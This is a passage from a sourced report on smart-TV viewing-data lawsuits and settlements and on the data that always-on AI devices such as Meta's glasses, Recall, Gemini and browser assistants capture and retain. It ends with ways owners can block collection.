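The FTC would now find it harder to get even 20 cents a set, because it sued Vizio under section 13(b) of the FTC Act and the Supreme Court ruled in 2021 that courts can't award money under that section. The FTC can still ask a court to stop the practice, and it can seek money through slower procedures or under more specific laws. States have their own powers to impose penalties, and they brought the newest television cases.

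### The Texas suits

On 15 December 2025, Texas attorney general Ken Paxton sued Samsung, LG, Sony, Hisense and TCL, accusing them of recording what people watched without consent and selling the information for advertising. Paxton said nearly 20 million people lived in affected Texan households, according to Bloomberg Law's *Samsung, Sony, LG, Chinese Companies Sued in Texas Privacy Cases* (2025), and gave the companies 30 days to stop or face further claims.

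MediaPost's *Texas Sues Smart TV Companies Over Privacy* quotes the complaint against Sony, which alleges secret monitoring "across streaming apps, cable, and even connected devices". The Northeastern measurements support the claim about connected devices, but not the one about streaming apps such as Netflix.

Paxton also asked for temporary restraining orders to stop the collection while the cases continued. Judges in different counties reached different answers.

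| Maker | Early rulings | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Hisense | Restraining order granted within days of the suit | Case still open in May 2026 |
| LG | Order refused on 19 December 2025, and Texas dropped its claims four days later | Settled in May 2026 |
| TCL | Order refused on 19 December 2025 | Case still open in May 2026 |
| Samsung | Order granted on 5 January 2026 and set aside the next day | Settled on 26 February 2026 |
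| Sony | None announced | Case still open in May 2026 |

The order against Hisense barred it from collecting, using, selling or sharing Texans' ACR data, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). That went further than the settlements with Samsung and LG, which allow both companies to continue using ACR if people agree.

Zuberi (2026) reported in *Texas AG, Samsung Reach Agreement on Smart TV Data Collection* that Samsung promised not to collect ACR data without Texans' express consent and to update its televisions promptly with new disclosures and consent screens. LG agreed to similar terms and must show a pop-up explaining how it may collect and use viewing data, publish the same explanation on its website, and offer a clear and simple way to opt out. Neither announcement mentions a payment or a test of what the televisions send after a viewer refuses data collection.

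The announcement of LG's settlement, reproduced in Texas Border Business' *Texas Families Gain Control Over TV Privacy Following Paxton’s Agreement with LG*, describes both informed consent before collection and an opt-out. The two are consistent if the opt-out is for people who agreed and later changed their minds. But if LG could treat a pop-up and an opt-out setting that owners can reach as informed consent, an owner who pressed the most prominent button would be little better protected than before. A law firm's summary in the National Law Review, *Texas Obtains Smart TV Privacy Settlement With LG* (2026), is closer to this weaker reading, since it presents the "meaningful, upfront opt-out" as the main change.

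LG also agreed not to transfer viewing data to the Chinese Communist Party. LG is a South Korean company, and the American LG sets in the 2024 audit sent their ACR traffic to servers in the United States. The promise may matter more as a model for the cases against Hisense and TCL, which are based in China, than as a change to LG's own practices.

### Allegations that sound like findings

Officials and companies both describe these cases as if a court had settled the facts. The Texas Attorney General's *Attorney General Ken Paxton Secures Major Win by Stopping Samsung* (2026) names Samsung as one of five companies "found to have been collecting" personal data through ACR, although no court had held a trial. A judge had granted a temporary order, which cited likely violations of the state's consumer protection law according to CyberInsider, but withdrew it the next day.

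The same press release accuses Samsung of capturing screenshots every 500 milliseconds. Samsung's documentation says the television samples the screen at that interval, but the 2024 audit recorded far too little traffic for it to have sent a picture each time. The press release should have said that the television sent fingerprints made from those samples.

Samsung said that the settlement "affirms" that its televisions do not spy on consumers, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Samsung updates TV data consent settings after Texas sues over 'spying'* (2026). Samsung overstated its position too, because settling while denying the claims proves neither the company's denial nor the state's accusation.

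A federal judge in California dismissed more than a dozen wiretap and privacy claims over Sony's televisions but let two common law claims proceed, according to Law360's *Sony Must Face Trimmed Suit Over Smart TV Data Collection*. At that stage, a judge decides whether the alleged facts would break the law if the plaintiffs proved them. The ruling therefore does not establish whether the televisions collected data as the plaintiffs allege.

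Amazon faces a proposed class action over ACR on Fire TV. It had not yet answered the suit when Levine (2026) described the case in *Amazon Fire TV Privacy Class Action Lawsuit (2026)*. The plaintiffs say the software captures every show, advert, pause and rewind. Amazon has denied using ACR so broadly, so its internal records could be decisive if the case gets far enough that Amazon has to produce them.

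By contrast, a jury heard both sides before it found against Google over Web & App Activity.

### California's cases against partial opt-outs

California has pursued businesses whose opt-outs don't work properly, a problem closer to what traffic tests measure. The California Consumer Privacy Act lets people stop a business from selling their personal information or sharing it for certain kinds of advertising. In January 2024 the state began checking whether streaming services and connected televisions honoured that right.

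Its first settlement from that effort was with Sling TV, a live television streaming service. According to the California Attorney General's *On Data Privacy Day, Attorney General Bonta Focuses on Surveillance Pricing* (2026), Sling sent people who wanted to opt out to its cookie settings, but turning off cookies wasn't enough. They also had to find a link to a web form and click through confirmation steps. Even logged-in customers had to enter their name, address, email and phone number, which Sling already had. Its apps on various living-room devices offered no way to opt out.

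In October 2025 Sling agreed to pay $530,000, put an opt-out inside those apps, and stop asking logged-in customers for details it already had. Sling disagreed with "certain characterizations" by the state, according to MediaPost's *Sling TV Settles Privacy Charges In California*.

Disney's customers could complete the opt-out process and still not be opted out. Duball explains in *California's attorney general issues largest CCPA fine to date* that the company offered a toggle, a web form and recognition of a browser's privacy signal, and that all of them fell short. According to the law firm Cooley (2026), the state also accused Disney of sending users of its television apps to other devices to opt out, while knowing that those requests would not affect data sharing by the television apps. That allegation is more serious than a complaint about a badly designed menu because people would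 have had good reason to think they had opted out.

Disney settled in February 2026 for $2.75 million, then the largest settlement under California's privacy law. Bloomberg Government's *Disney Hit With Record Fine in California Privacy Settlement* (2026) quotes Attorney General Rob Bonta as saying that "businesses can't force people to go device-by-device or service-by-service." If each opt-out covered only one service on one device, a family with two services on four devices might have to opt out eight times, and again whenever it bought a new device.

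California found no compliant opt-out in any of the 21 mobile apps made by the games company Jam City, which paid $1.4 million in November 2025.

These orders protect people by limiting how companies share their data. A Disney customer who opts out can stop the company from selling their viewing history, but Disney can still collect it and use it for its own purposes within the law.

### European action over televisions

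European Union law generally requires consent before a company stores information on someone's device or reads information from it, unless that is strictly necessary for a service the person asked for. Using ACR to identify programmes for advertisers would be hard to fit into that exception. In principle, then, ACR should stay off on a European television until the owner opts in, so the owner shouldn't need an opt-out.

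Enforcement against television makers has been sparse. Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, reported in 2020 that most smart TV privacy policies in the country had serious faults, but it had no power to penalise breaches of consumer law.

In the newest case, Citizens Voice sued LG in Lisbon's civil court over alleged data collection and recording of conversations in people's homes, according to Notícias de Coimbra's *Tem uma televisão LG em casa?* (2026). LG had already denied in September that its televisions record while on standby. It confirmed that they scan the home network and called this standard in the industry, Popa (2026) reported in *LG's denial confirms the part that applies to every smart TV*. Even if the practice is standard, that doesn't show that owners agreed to it. The purpose of the scan and where the results go matter more under European law, and the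 Portuguese court could ask LG about both.

### Do penalties and retesting deter?

There is some reason to think that legal action and outside research change companies' practices. Samsung agreed to new consent screens ten weeks after Texas sued. Vizio went from collecting data by default to asking first. VIDAA started requiring a login, without a court order, after the Northeastern researchers found its security flaw.

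Televisions are also unusually easy to police, because anyone can buy one and record what it sends, and the company can't tell which customers are researchers. Criminologists have generally found that people are deterred more by how likely they are to be caught than by how severe the punishment is. If the same is true of companies, regular tests by universities and reviewers such as RTINGS could deter them more than a larger fine would. In the earlier calculation, raising the chance of being caught from one in ten to nine in ten would cut the penalty needed from about $818 million to $91 million.

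With its 2017 Vizio order, the FTC showed the whole industry that it expected makers to ask before collecting viewing data. Eight years later, Consumer Reports still found Fire TV's viewing-data settings switched on by default, and Texas was accusing five other makers of collecting without consent. An order binds only the company it names, and its competitors may reasonably expect that enforcement against them will come late and bring small penalties.

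Repeat tests also show only what a television sends. Disney could have kept sharing data from its servers without changing anything a household could record.

Orders do seem to change consent screens, which a regulator can specify in a sentence and check with a photograph. It is much less clear whether they change data collection after someone refuses, because nobody has published measurements of the same televisions before and after an order. The Northeastern study, published eight months after Samsung's settlement with Texas, found some Samsung traffic after an opt-out, but the recordings may predate Samsung's changes.

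The companies do most of the checking themselves. Sling has to run a compliance programme for three years, according to White & Case's *California’s Attorney General reaches $530,000 settlement with streaming service provider*. Disney has to report to the state every 60 days until it complies, and yearly for three years, according to Willkie's *California prosecutors reach $2.75 million settlement with Disney for privacy violations* (2026). A regulator can hold a company to these reports, but a company that misunderstands its own systems, as Amazon did with Alexa's location data, can report in good faith that they work.

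An order could instead require an independent traffic test with the setting off, repeated after each major software update, with the results published. Even 300 short runs per model would be a modest addition to the assessments Vizio already has to buy. The tests would check what the device sends after the user has made a choice on the consent screen, though someone would still need to inspect the servers.

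### Whether the 2017 order still binds Vizio

The order still binds Vizio unless the court has since changed it. Its bans on misleading statements and on collecting viewing data without consent have no end date. It also requires Vizio to obtain assessments and create compliance records for 20 years, until 2037.

Vizio remained bound by the order after Walmart bought it in December 2024, because the order covers Vizio's "successors and assigns". Walmart is not automatically bound as a parent company, but the consent rules also apply to anyone who knows of the order and works with Vizio to collect viewing data. That probably includes Walmart if it takes part. Vizio had to notify the regulators of the sale within 14 days. Its duty to give new managers a copy of the order had ended in 2022.

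If the traffic that continued after the opt-out in the 2026 measurements contained viewing data, Vizio may have breached a federal court order, and a judge could hold it in contempt. If the traffic was routine diagnostics, as Vizio says, there may be no breach. The order defines viewing data as any information about the content viewed on the television and anything derived from it, so a diagnostic report that named the programme would count.

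The regular assessments may not settle the matter soon. Vizio had to send the regulators only the first assessment automatically. It keeps later ones until the regulators ask for them. If the judge signed the order soon after the parties filed it, the current two-year assessment period ends around August 2027, and the assessment is due about two months later.

The FTC can send Vizio a written request for records and a sworn report, and Vizio has ten days to answer. Its staff can also pose as customers, buy a television and test it without telling the company. With a recording from that television and the matching records from Vizio's servers, they could find out what the messages contain and what Vizio does with them, which the researchers could not.

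## What always-on assistants capture and what their settings control

The orders against Vizio, Samsung and LG concern what a television recognises on its screen. An always-on assistant is an AI assistant that takes in sound, images or screen contents continuously or without a command for each use, so it can also capture conversations, rooms and other people.

Meta sells Ray-Ban and Oakley glasses with a camera, microphones and an assistant called Meta AI. *Smart glasses may be feeding your face to AI* (Komando, 2026) reports that Meta sold more than 7 million pairs in 2025. Samsung's glasses, which have a camera and Google's Gemini assistant, should reach American shops in mid-December 2026. Wearable recorders such as the Bee wristband listen to conversations and turn them into summaries and reminders. On some Windows laptops, Microsoft's Recall takes screenshots so the owner can search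 for things they saw earlier. Other assistants run inside a web browser or come with a phone.

More of these devices are on the way. CBS News' *Ready or not, here come the AI gadgets* mentions bag charms, digital work badges and a handheld device from Meta. OpenAI is reportedly developing a screenless speaker with extra sensors and a "proactive" assistant, according to Mirchandani's *OpenAI’s first hardware product sounds more like a companion than a speaker* (2026). PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Redefine Smart Speakers With First AI Device* (2026) puts the price between $300 and $400. An assistant that speaks unprompted has to take in some information before anyone gives it a command, so a wake word would no longer mark when it starts doing so.

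| Product | What it captures | When | What leaves the device |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's glasses, used as a camera | Photos and videos | When the wearer presses a button or asks | Nothing, unless the wearer shares them or has turned on cloud storage |
| Meta AI on the same glasses | Speech, and a picture if the question seems to need one | After "Hey Meta" or a press of the touchpad, or throughout a "Live AI" conversation | Speech and pictures, to Meta |
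| Bee wristband | Nearby conversation | Continuously, unless muted | Conversation data, which the company turns into summaries |
| Recall | Pictures of the screen | Every few seconds, once the owner turns it on | Nothing, in normal use |
| AI extensions in a browser | The contents of web pages | When the user asks, and sometimes automatically | Page contents, to the extension's maker |
| Gemini on a phone | Requests, and the camera or screen if the owner shares them | When the owner opens it or says the wake word | The request and whatever the owner shared, to Google |

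Bee's main control is a mute button, which acts at the sensing stage like the one on an Echo. The company said in 2025 that it did not keep audio, but it does keep the information its AI extracts from conversations. It can therefore build up a written account of months of a wearer's life without storing any recordings. People who trust a start-up with their conversations also have to trust any company that later buys it. Amazon agreed to buy Bee in July 2025, and Meta bought Limitless, which made a recording pendant, that December.

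### Photos that never reach the camera roll

Meta (2026) says the photos a wearer takes with its glasses can be seen by "You, and only you — unless you choose to share them." This promise covers only one of the two kinds of picture the glasses take, those meant for the wearer's gallery. Gallery photos stay on the glasses until the wearer imports them to a phone. If the wearer turns on an optional setting called cloud media, Meta also stores them on its servers for 30 days. Meta says it doesn't use them for advertising or to train AI, whether or not cloud media is on.

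The second kind is the picture Meta AI takes when someone asks about something in front of them. It doesn't appear in the camera roll. As of August 2026, Meta stored these pictures and had contractors review and label them, according to Engadget's *Are Ray-Ban Meta glasses a privacy risk?* (2026). Meta's promise still holds on the narrowest reading, since the company counts using Meta AI as a way of sharing. But someone who asks what kind of plant they are looking at probably thinks they are only asking a question, and would be surprised to learn that Meta keeps the photo.

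### Voice storage after April 2025

In April 2025, Meta emailed owners of its Ray-Ban glasses about two changes. It removed the setting that let them stop Meta from storing their voice recordings, MacRumors' *Meta Now Collects More Data From Ray-Bans to Bolster AI* (2025) reported, and it turned on Meta AI's use of the camera for everyone who kept "Hey Meta" on. That left owners to delete recordings by hand or give up voice control, The Decoder noted. Meta said the changes would make the assistant easier to use and improve its products.

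According to Meta's *AI Glasses Voice Privacy Notice* (2025), Meta keeps recordings and transcripts for up to a year, and trained reviewers listen to some recordings with the pitch altered. When Meta's systems detect a false activation, they label it a "false wake" and delete it within 90 days of detection. A false activation that the systems miss can therefore be kept for the full year. If the owner deletes a recording, Meta also deletes its transcript and associated data.

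Meta's glasses don't appear to need this storage to work. Under the same notice, owners of the older model, Ray-Ban Stories, could turn storage off and still use voice controls, and Meta deleted each recording as soon as it had processed it. Owners in the European Union can still refuse storage on the current glasses, according to Engadget. Meta AI is more capable than the old voice controls and may benefit more from training on real speech, which gives Meta a reason to want the recordings.

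### What contractors in Nairobi saw

In February 2026, the Swedish newspapers Svenska Dagbladet and Göteborgs-Posten reported that workers in Nairobi were viewing intimate pictures and video from Meta's glasses. The workers labelled images for Sama, an outsourcing company that Meta had hired to help train its AI. They described seeing people undress, use the toilet and have sex, as well as bank cards and private documents. "I don't think they know," one said of the people in the videos, as quoted in PetaPixel's *Disturbing Report Says Workers are Watching Private Footage* (2026).

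Some of these wearers may have asked Meta AI a question without thinking about who would see the picture. Others may not have asked anything. UploadVR's *Subcontractors See Intimate Meta AI Visual Queries From Smart Glasses* explains how an ordinary false activation can end with a stranger looking at a photo:

1. The glasses mistake some other sound for "Hey Meta".
2. Meta AI treats the words that follow as a request and decides whether it needs a picture to answer. At first wearers had to say "look and tell me", but since late 2024 the assistant has worked this out from context.
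3. The glasses take a picture and send it to Meta. During a Live AI conversation, available in the United States and Canada, they can send video.
4. Meta passes a portion of the exchanges to contractors, who rate how good the answers were.

Nobody outside Meta knows how often this happens or what share of the pictures is sent for review, but even if it is very rare, millions of glasses could produce a steady supply of unintended pictures. If 7 million pairs each took one a month, that would be about 230,000 pictures a day. If Meta sent one in a thousand of those for review, contractors would see about 230 a day.

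Meta replied that the light on the front of the glasses always comes on when they capture images, and that it filters visual data before review, such as by blurring faces. The workers said the filter missed some things. Meta's reply confirms that people review the images, so the dispute is mainly over how well the filter works. Even a perfect face filter wouldn't hide a naked body or a card number. The evidence for what got through is the workers' testimony. Sama's security rules kept recording devices out of the building, which would also have kept the workers from taking copies to support their testimony.

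Meta then ended its contract with Sama, according to The Next Web's *Meta cancelled the contract*. The workers who had described the work lost it, but human review continued. Engadget found Meta still using contractors that August.

A lawsuit followed in the United States. In *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*, Gioino (2026) contrasts the suit with Meta's privacy marketing. The plaintiffs argue that no reasonable consumer would expect a stranger to watch such scenes, which is close to the second question in the FTC's test for deception. By November, more than 70 people had sued over workers seeing their private photos and videos, according to Komando.

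### The switch that Meta added in September 2026

Seven months after the Swedish report, Meta began letting owners opt out of having these pictures stored and used for training (Bell, *Meta will stop training its AI on 'visual data'*, 2026). The switch is called "Store visual data from AI experiences". According to Meta's help page, as summarised in The News International's *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (2026), Meta does not store new pictures, show them to reviewers or train on them when the switch is off.

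The glasses can still answer questions about what the wearer sees, and Meta mentions only visual reminders as a feature that may suffer. Presumably, then, the picture still goes to Meta's servers, and the setting controls what happens to it there. The setting also doesn't cover "metadata", which includes AI-written descriptions of the picture. Amazon left the same gap when it deleted Alexa recordings but kept the transcripts. A sentence describing a man undressing in his bedroom is less intrusive than the photograph, but a company can search it far more easily and store it for longer at almost no cost.

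The glasses now have at least five controls over data, in different places in the app.

| Control | What it stops | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| "Hey Meta", switched off | Listening for the wake word, and so most false activations | Meta AI, through the touchpad |
| Cloud media, switched off | Storage of gallery photos on Meta's servers | Pictures taken to answer questions |
| "Store visual data from AI experiences", switched off | Storage, review and training with new pictures from questions | Voice recordings, text descriptions and pictures already processed |
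| Deleting the voice activity log | Storage of past recordings | New recordings |
| "Additional Data", refused | Optional reports on how the owner uses the glasses | Pictures and voice recordings |

Android Central's *I protect my privacy while using Meta smart glasses* is the source for the touchpad exception, and Meta says the last choice doesn't cover photos and videos. A wearer who refused "Additional Data" during setup could easily think they had already refused the rest.

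Apple faced a similar scandal in 2019, when The Guardian reported that contractors listened to Siri recordings. Apple then made human review opt-in. Meta made it opt-out for its glasses, so pictures from owners who don't know about the setting remain available for review. Someone who uses the glasses only for music and calls loses nothing by opting out.

### Recall's move to opt-in and the limits of its filter

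Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 and planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers then found that it kept its database in plain text, which anyone who got into the computer could read. Microsoft withdrew the feature, encrypted the database, required owners to sign in before viewing it, and made it opt-in, all without an order from a regulator. Setup on many new laptops still includes a screen encouraging the owner to turn Recall on.

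Recall senses and stores data but does not collect it, because its pictures stay on the computer. An unencrypted copy of everything on the screen is still a serious risk if someone else can access it. Recall therefore has a filter, on by default, that is meant to keep out passwords, card numbers and national identity numbers.

The Register's *Tested* (2025) describes a trial of this filter on a Lenovo laptop.

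| Information on the screen | Left out | Captured |
|---|---|---|
| Payment card | Card details on Microsoft's own site, and on a test page with payment wording | The test page once the tester removed wording such as "Enter payment info" |
| Passwords | Chrome's password manager, and a text file containing the words "username" and "password" | A similar list without those words |
| Social Security number | All but the first three digits, after the label "My SS#:" | The whole number, after the label "Soc:" |
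| Passport photo | When fully visible | When another window partly covered it |
| Bank account | The page with the account and routing numbers | The balance and a list of deposits |

The filter seems to rely heavily on the words around a number. It did well on ordinary shopping pages, as it had in an earlier test by Tom's Hardware. In that test, it left out the card details on two shops' payment pages but captured card details typed into another form. People's own notes are harder to filter because people label things however they like. Some information, such as a search about an illness, has no recognisable format.

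Microsoft says the filter "helps reduce" the storage of such data, and neither test contradicts that, but owners may expect more from a setting called "Filter sensitive information". If someone saw 20 sensitive screens a day, even a filter that caught 99% of them would miss 73 in a year, and a single one showing a password could be enough for a thief.

Owners can also exclude particular websites from Recall, but Microsoft says parts of an excluded site can still appear in, for example, a picture of the browser's history. Recall doesn't capture private browsing windows in the main browsers. The browser company Brave used this exemption to block Recall altogether, by having Windows treat every tab as private. Peter Snyder, a researcher at Brave, was worried about people whose abusive partners can use their computer. Such a partner may well know the PIN, and The Register's tester opened the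 whole Recall history with a PIN, even from a second computer through remote-access software.

A traffic test would not detect any of this, because no data needs to leave the laptop. But owners can check Recall more easily than any television in the earlier tests, by typing an invented card number into a form and then searching the snapshots for it.

### Gemini with its activity switch off

Google's main privacy control for Gemini is "Keep Activity", which it called "Gemini Apps Activity" until 2025. The old name resembled Web & App Activity, and the switch works in a similar way, since Google still receives every request when it is off. Google's terms in late 2025 gave these periods:

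| Situation | How long Google keeps the chat |
|---|---|
| Switch on, nothing changed | 18 months, or 3 or 36 if the owner chooses |
| Switch off, or a temporary chat | Up to 72 hours |
| A reviewer has already seen the chat | Up to three years, separated from the account, even if the owner deletes their history |

Google says it keeps chats for 72 hours to answer the user and keep the service safe. An assistant needs the start of a conversation to make sense of the end, but few conversations last three days, so safety checks have to justify most of that period. With the switch off, Google doesn't use new chats to train its models unless the owner sends them as feedback. The switch therefore makes a real difference to how Google stores and uses chats, but an owner who wants to keep a chat away from reviewers has to turn it off before the chat begins.

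Gemini's activity setting doesn't determine what Gemini can reach on the phone; other controls do. In mid-2025 Google emailed Android users that Gemini would be able to help with their phone calls, messages and WhatsApp whether the activity setting was on or off. The setting had never covered access to apps, but an owner who had turned it off to limit Gemini in general could reasonably have taken the email to mean that Google was ignoring their choice.

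### Assistants that read web pages

*Big Help or Big Brother?* (2025), by Yash Vekaria and colleagues, tested popular AI assistants that run as browser extensions, summarising pages and answering questions about them. Its methods were similar to those of the 2024 television audit, which Vekaria also worked on. The researchers recorded and decrypted the extensions' traffic while visiting ordinary pages and pages behind a login. They also browsed as an invented person, then asked each assistant questions to find out what it had inferred.

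Some extensions contacted their servers automatically. Several sent the full contents of the page. One, Merlin, also sent what the user typed into forms, which could include health details or a Social Security number. Sider and TinaMind shared users' questions with Google Analytics, along with information that could identify the users. Several assistants inferred users' age, sex, income or interests and used this to tailor later answers on unrelated sites. Perplexity's extension showed no sign of this profiling, which suggests that an assistant can be useful without it.

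Browsers suit this kind of audit because the tester controls the computer and can decrypt the traffic without rooting a device. The results also show why a website's settings don't protect its users from extensions. A hospital can keep trackers off its patient portal, but an extension reads the page after it reaches the patient's screen. The tests predate the browsers that OpenAI and Perplexity built around an assistant, so the findings may not apply to them.

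### A court order that overrode the delete button

ChatGPT users can delete a chat, and OpenAI normally erased deleted chats from its servers within 30 days. In May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all the output records it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had asked it to delete. The New York Times and other publishers were suing OpenAI for copyright infringement, and they argued that deleted chats might contain evidence, such as ChatGPT reproducing their articles.

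OpenAI objected that the order conflicted with its promises to users, who had no part in the dispute. It stored the chats separately and restricted access to them. The obligation to save new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after about four and a half months, but OpenAI still had to keep the ones it had already saved.

A court overrode OpenAI's promise to delete chats, as can happen to any company that stores data. OpenAI had not lied about its delete button or made an engineering mistake like Amazon's. Users who pressed "delete" during those months saw the chat disappear as usual.

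The order did not affect business customers with a "zero data retention" agreement, under which OpenAI doesn't store their requests. A court can order a company to keep the data it has, but there is much less to preserve if the data never arrived or the company discarded it at once. This is a practical reason to prefer a setting that stops data from being sent, or at least from being stored, over the right to delete it later.

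### Whether an assistant is harder to refuse than a television

Makers argue that people want these features and can leave them off. This argument has considerable merit. Nobody buys a television for its automatic content recognition (ACR), but millions of people have bought Meta's glasses, partly for the ability to ask about their surroundings. Engadget notes that this can be a great help to blind people. The argument is strongest for Recall, which is off until the owner turns it on, and leaving it off disables nothing else on the laptop. It is weaker for Meta's voice recordings, because American owners can't use the voice feature without having their recordings stored, so sales of the glasses show demand for the assistant without showing that people want Meta to keep what they say to it.

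Refusing to send data is harder with an assistant than with a television, because an assistant needs the data to answer a question, while a television plays films just as well with ACR off. The Decoder reported that wearers of Meta's glasses couldn't turn off the processing of their speech and images while using the AI features. Unless the device can process the data itself, or the maker uses private cloud processing designed to keep its own staff from reading the data, the owner has to send it or lose the feature. Refusing storage, review and training should be easier, since the assistant needs none of them to answer the question, but the owner can't check that those refusals are honored, just as with Alexa+.

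One advantage of assistants needing data to work is that owners often know when they are sharing it. Someone who asks their glasses to translate a menu expects the picture to be sent somewhere, whereas few people watching football expect the television to send data about the match. Owners are much less aware of sharing data when a recorder runs all day or an extension starts by itself.

Any failure does more harm when the data is richer. A photograph of a family, for example, can reveal more than a television fingerprint that shows which film they watched. The Recall tests showed that rich data is also harder to filter, because sensitive details can appear anywhere in it.

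Large files are easier to detect in a traffic test, but only if the device sends them in their original form. A photograph is thousands of times larger than a batch of fingerprints from Werneck's Hisense, so a tester should notice if the device sends one. Transcripts are much smaller. At the pace of the television dialogue in the 2020 speaker tests, about 125 words a minute, sixteen hours of non-stop talk would be 120,000 words, or roughly 700 kilobytes. A recorder that transcribed speech itself could therefore send a whole day of conversation using less data than one high-quality photo. Processing data on the device is usually better for privacy, but it can make anything the device sends harder to detect.

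A television owner can delete last year's viewing log without regret because it is useful mainly to advertisers. But an assistant that remembers last year's conversations can remind its owner what the doctor recommended, so deleting that history means losing something useful. The loss grows the longer the owner uses the product. People who are unsure whether to allow this memory would do better to refuse early, when they have little to lose, though that is also when they know least about what the assistant will learn.

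A memory feature can make stored data more visible, because owners can ask the assistant what it has saved about them. The answer may be incomplete, and deleting a conversation may not delete the details saved from it. In 2025 OpenAI stored ChatGPT's saved memories separately from chats, so users who wanted to remove something had to delete both the memory and the chat.

### People nearby have no setting

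Every control described so far belongs to the device's owner. Someone who walks past a person wearing Meta's glasses hasn't accepted any terms and has no settings to change, so refusing is harder for them than for the owner of any television. "I had no say," a woman filmed without her consent told CBS News in *Woman covertly filmed by Meta AI smart glasses*. The makers' argument that people can leave the feature off doesn't apply to her.

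An amended complaint of 31 August 2026 added bystanders who had never bought the glasses to the American lawsuit, according to Fortune (2026). In Germany, the digital rights group HateAid filed a criminal complaint against Meta and retailers that sell the glasses, as Reuters reported in *German advocacy group lodges criminal complaint over Meta AI glasses* (2026). Texas has opened an investigation, and more than 70 organisations have warned Meta against adding face recognition, according to Biometric Update's *Texas AG opens investigation into Meta glasses over privacy, biometric concerns* (2026).

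US senators Ron Wyden and Ed Markey have asked Meta whether bystanders can ever get their data deleted. Deletion would be difficult even for a willing company. A bystander usually doesn't know the wearer's name or when the picture was taken, and Meta doesn't know who the bystander is. To find every picture of one person, Meta would have to use facial recognition, which the 70 organisations want it to leave out. The September switch can avoid this problem by stopping new pictures from being stored, but the wearer decides whether to use it.

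Meta's glasses have a capture light, a white LED on the front that shows bystanders when the camera is in use. Meta points out that phones and action cameras have nothing like it. Covering the light disables the camera, and since July 2026 Meta has been extending this to lights that someone has broken or altered. Engadget found companies selling accessories to block the light without triggering the detection. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Meta added a privacy-safety feature to its AI glasses*, adds that some people don't know what the light means or can't see it well in daylight. People who notice it can object or walk away, which is easier in a café than on a crowded train. Hosts have more power because they can ask guests to take the glasses off.

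The Financial Times reported in July 2026 that Meta was testing "super-sensing" prototype glasses that would record sound continuously and take a photo every few seconds, so the wearer could later ask about what they had seen or heard. At one photo every five seconds, the glasses would take 8,640 in a twelve-hour day. A light meant to warn of an occasional photo would mean little at that rate. Neither Meta nor the wearer would have access to the raw sound and pictures, which would protect bystanders from some of the harm the Nairobi workers described, but any information the assistant stored about them would remain.

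Meta executives have discussed leaving the light off while these features run, according to the same report, though the plan could change. Meta said it doesn't comment on prototypes and wants the glasses to be "loved by both people wearing them and those around them". In its published answer about the light, Meta promises a signal whenever the glasses capture content "for your gallery". Photos that go only to the assistant would never enter the gallery, so Meta could leave the light off without breaking that promise as written.

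## Ways to block collection without relying on the maker's setting

Owners who can't verify a privacy setting on their own devices have options that don't rely on it, just as a host can ask guests to take off their smart glasses rather than trust Meta's settings. Some of these options are as simple as unplugging a cable, while others depend on cryptography that the owner never sees.

### Keeping a television offline

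Côté found that every television in the RTINGS tests worked as an offline screen for HDMI devices after initial setup. A disconnected set has no obvious way to send viewing data. The owner loses the built-in apps and any voice features that need a server. The set also stops updating itself, though this matters less when nobody can attack it over the internet.

On the Roku Pro Series, Côté found no simple menu option to turn off the internet connection after setup. The alternatives were to unplug the network cable or remove the set from the Wi-Fi network. AppleInsider's *Disconnect your LG television from the internet, now* (2026) tells LG owners to unplug the cable and make the set forget the Wi-Fi details, since it can otherwise rejoin the network. It also warns that adding an Apple TV box isn't enough while the television stays online, because the television can still recognise whatever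 the box displays.

If the television reconnects, it will normally appear in the router's list of connected devices. An owner who reconnects it on purpose, for example to install an update, could record its traffic to check whether it sends fingerprints saved while offline.

Most people will then plug in a streaming box, and its maker will collect their data instead. Côté had to accept much the same policies on a Roku Ultra box as on a Roku television. Amazon's Fire TV Stick 4K Max required an Amazon account. The Apple TV 4K worked without an Apple account at first, but its owner eventually needs one to install apps.

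Switching to a streaming box can still be worthwhile. A box can track viewing across the apps it runs, but unlike a television's automatic content recognition (ACR), it doesn't normally capture the picture from a laptop or games console plugged into another input. It is also cheaper to replace than a television. Owners who want to avoid both the television maker and the box maker can play Blu-ray discs or use a computer as a media player, though these are less convenient and a computer has its own privacy settings to manage.

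Even a screen without its own internet connection can lead to unwanted software on the computer it is connected to. According to Techdirt, some LG monitors have caused an installer app to appear on connected computers since at least 2024. The app arrived through Windows Update as though it were a driver, and people then saw pop-up adverts for McAfee's security software. The report is evidence of unwanted advertising, but not of LG collecting what was on the screen. An owner could find the app in the computer's list of installed programs.

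### Switches, shutters and lights

A switch that physically cuts power to a microphone works regardless of what the software does, whereas a mute button in an app relies on the software to stop using the sound. *Are You Really Muted?* (2022), a study of video-call apps by Yang, West and colleagues, found that Cisco's Webex kept measuring sound from the microphone while the user was muted and sent statistics about its volume to Cisco's servers. From data like this, the researchers could tell with about 82% accuracy which of six background activities, such as cooking or typing, was under way. Cisco changed the app after they reported the problem.

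It can be hard to tell whether a speaker's mute button cuts power to the microphone. A muted Echo that doesn't respond to its wake word could still have a powered microphone. To confirm Amazon's statement that the button cuts the power, someone has to open the speaker and test the circuit, and the result may not apply to later models.

Muting a television's microphone wouldn't stop ACR on a set like Werneck's Hisense, which fingerprints its own sound output.

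A camera shutter is much easier to verify, because the owner can close it and check that the picture is blocked. It costs almost nothing and fails mainly when someone forgets to close it, but it leaves the microphone working.

A recording light doesn't block collection, and it is reliable only if the camera can't run without it. In 2013, Matthew Brocker and Stephen Checkoway of Johns Hopkins University reprogrammed the camera chip in older MacBooks to record with the light off. They didn't need physical access to the computer or an administrator's password. Their result doesn't apply to newer laptops with different circuits, but it shows that an unlit light is weak evidence that a camera is off if rewritable software controls the light.

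### Blocking trackers on the home network

Someone who wants to keep a device online can block the servers that receive unwanted data. Pi-hole, a popular free program that runs on a small computer at home, does this using the domain name system (DNS), which devices use to find a server's numeric address from its name. Pi-hole answers those lookups and returns an unusable address if the name is on a blocklist.

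In *The TV is Smart and Full of Trackers*, Varmarken, Le and colleagues (2020) tested four sets of blocklists on ten Roku apps and ten Fire TV apps. They opened each app without a blocklist and then with each set, played videos, and noted any adverts or faults. The totals for both platforms show the trade-off between blocking adverts and causing faults.

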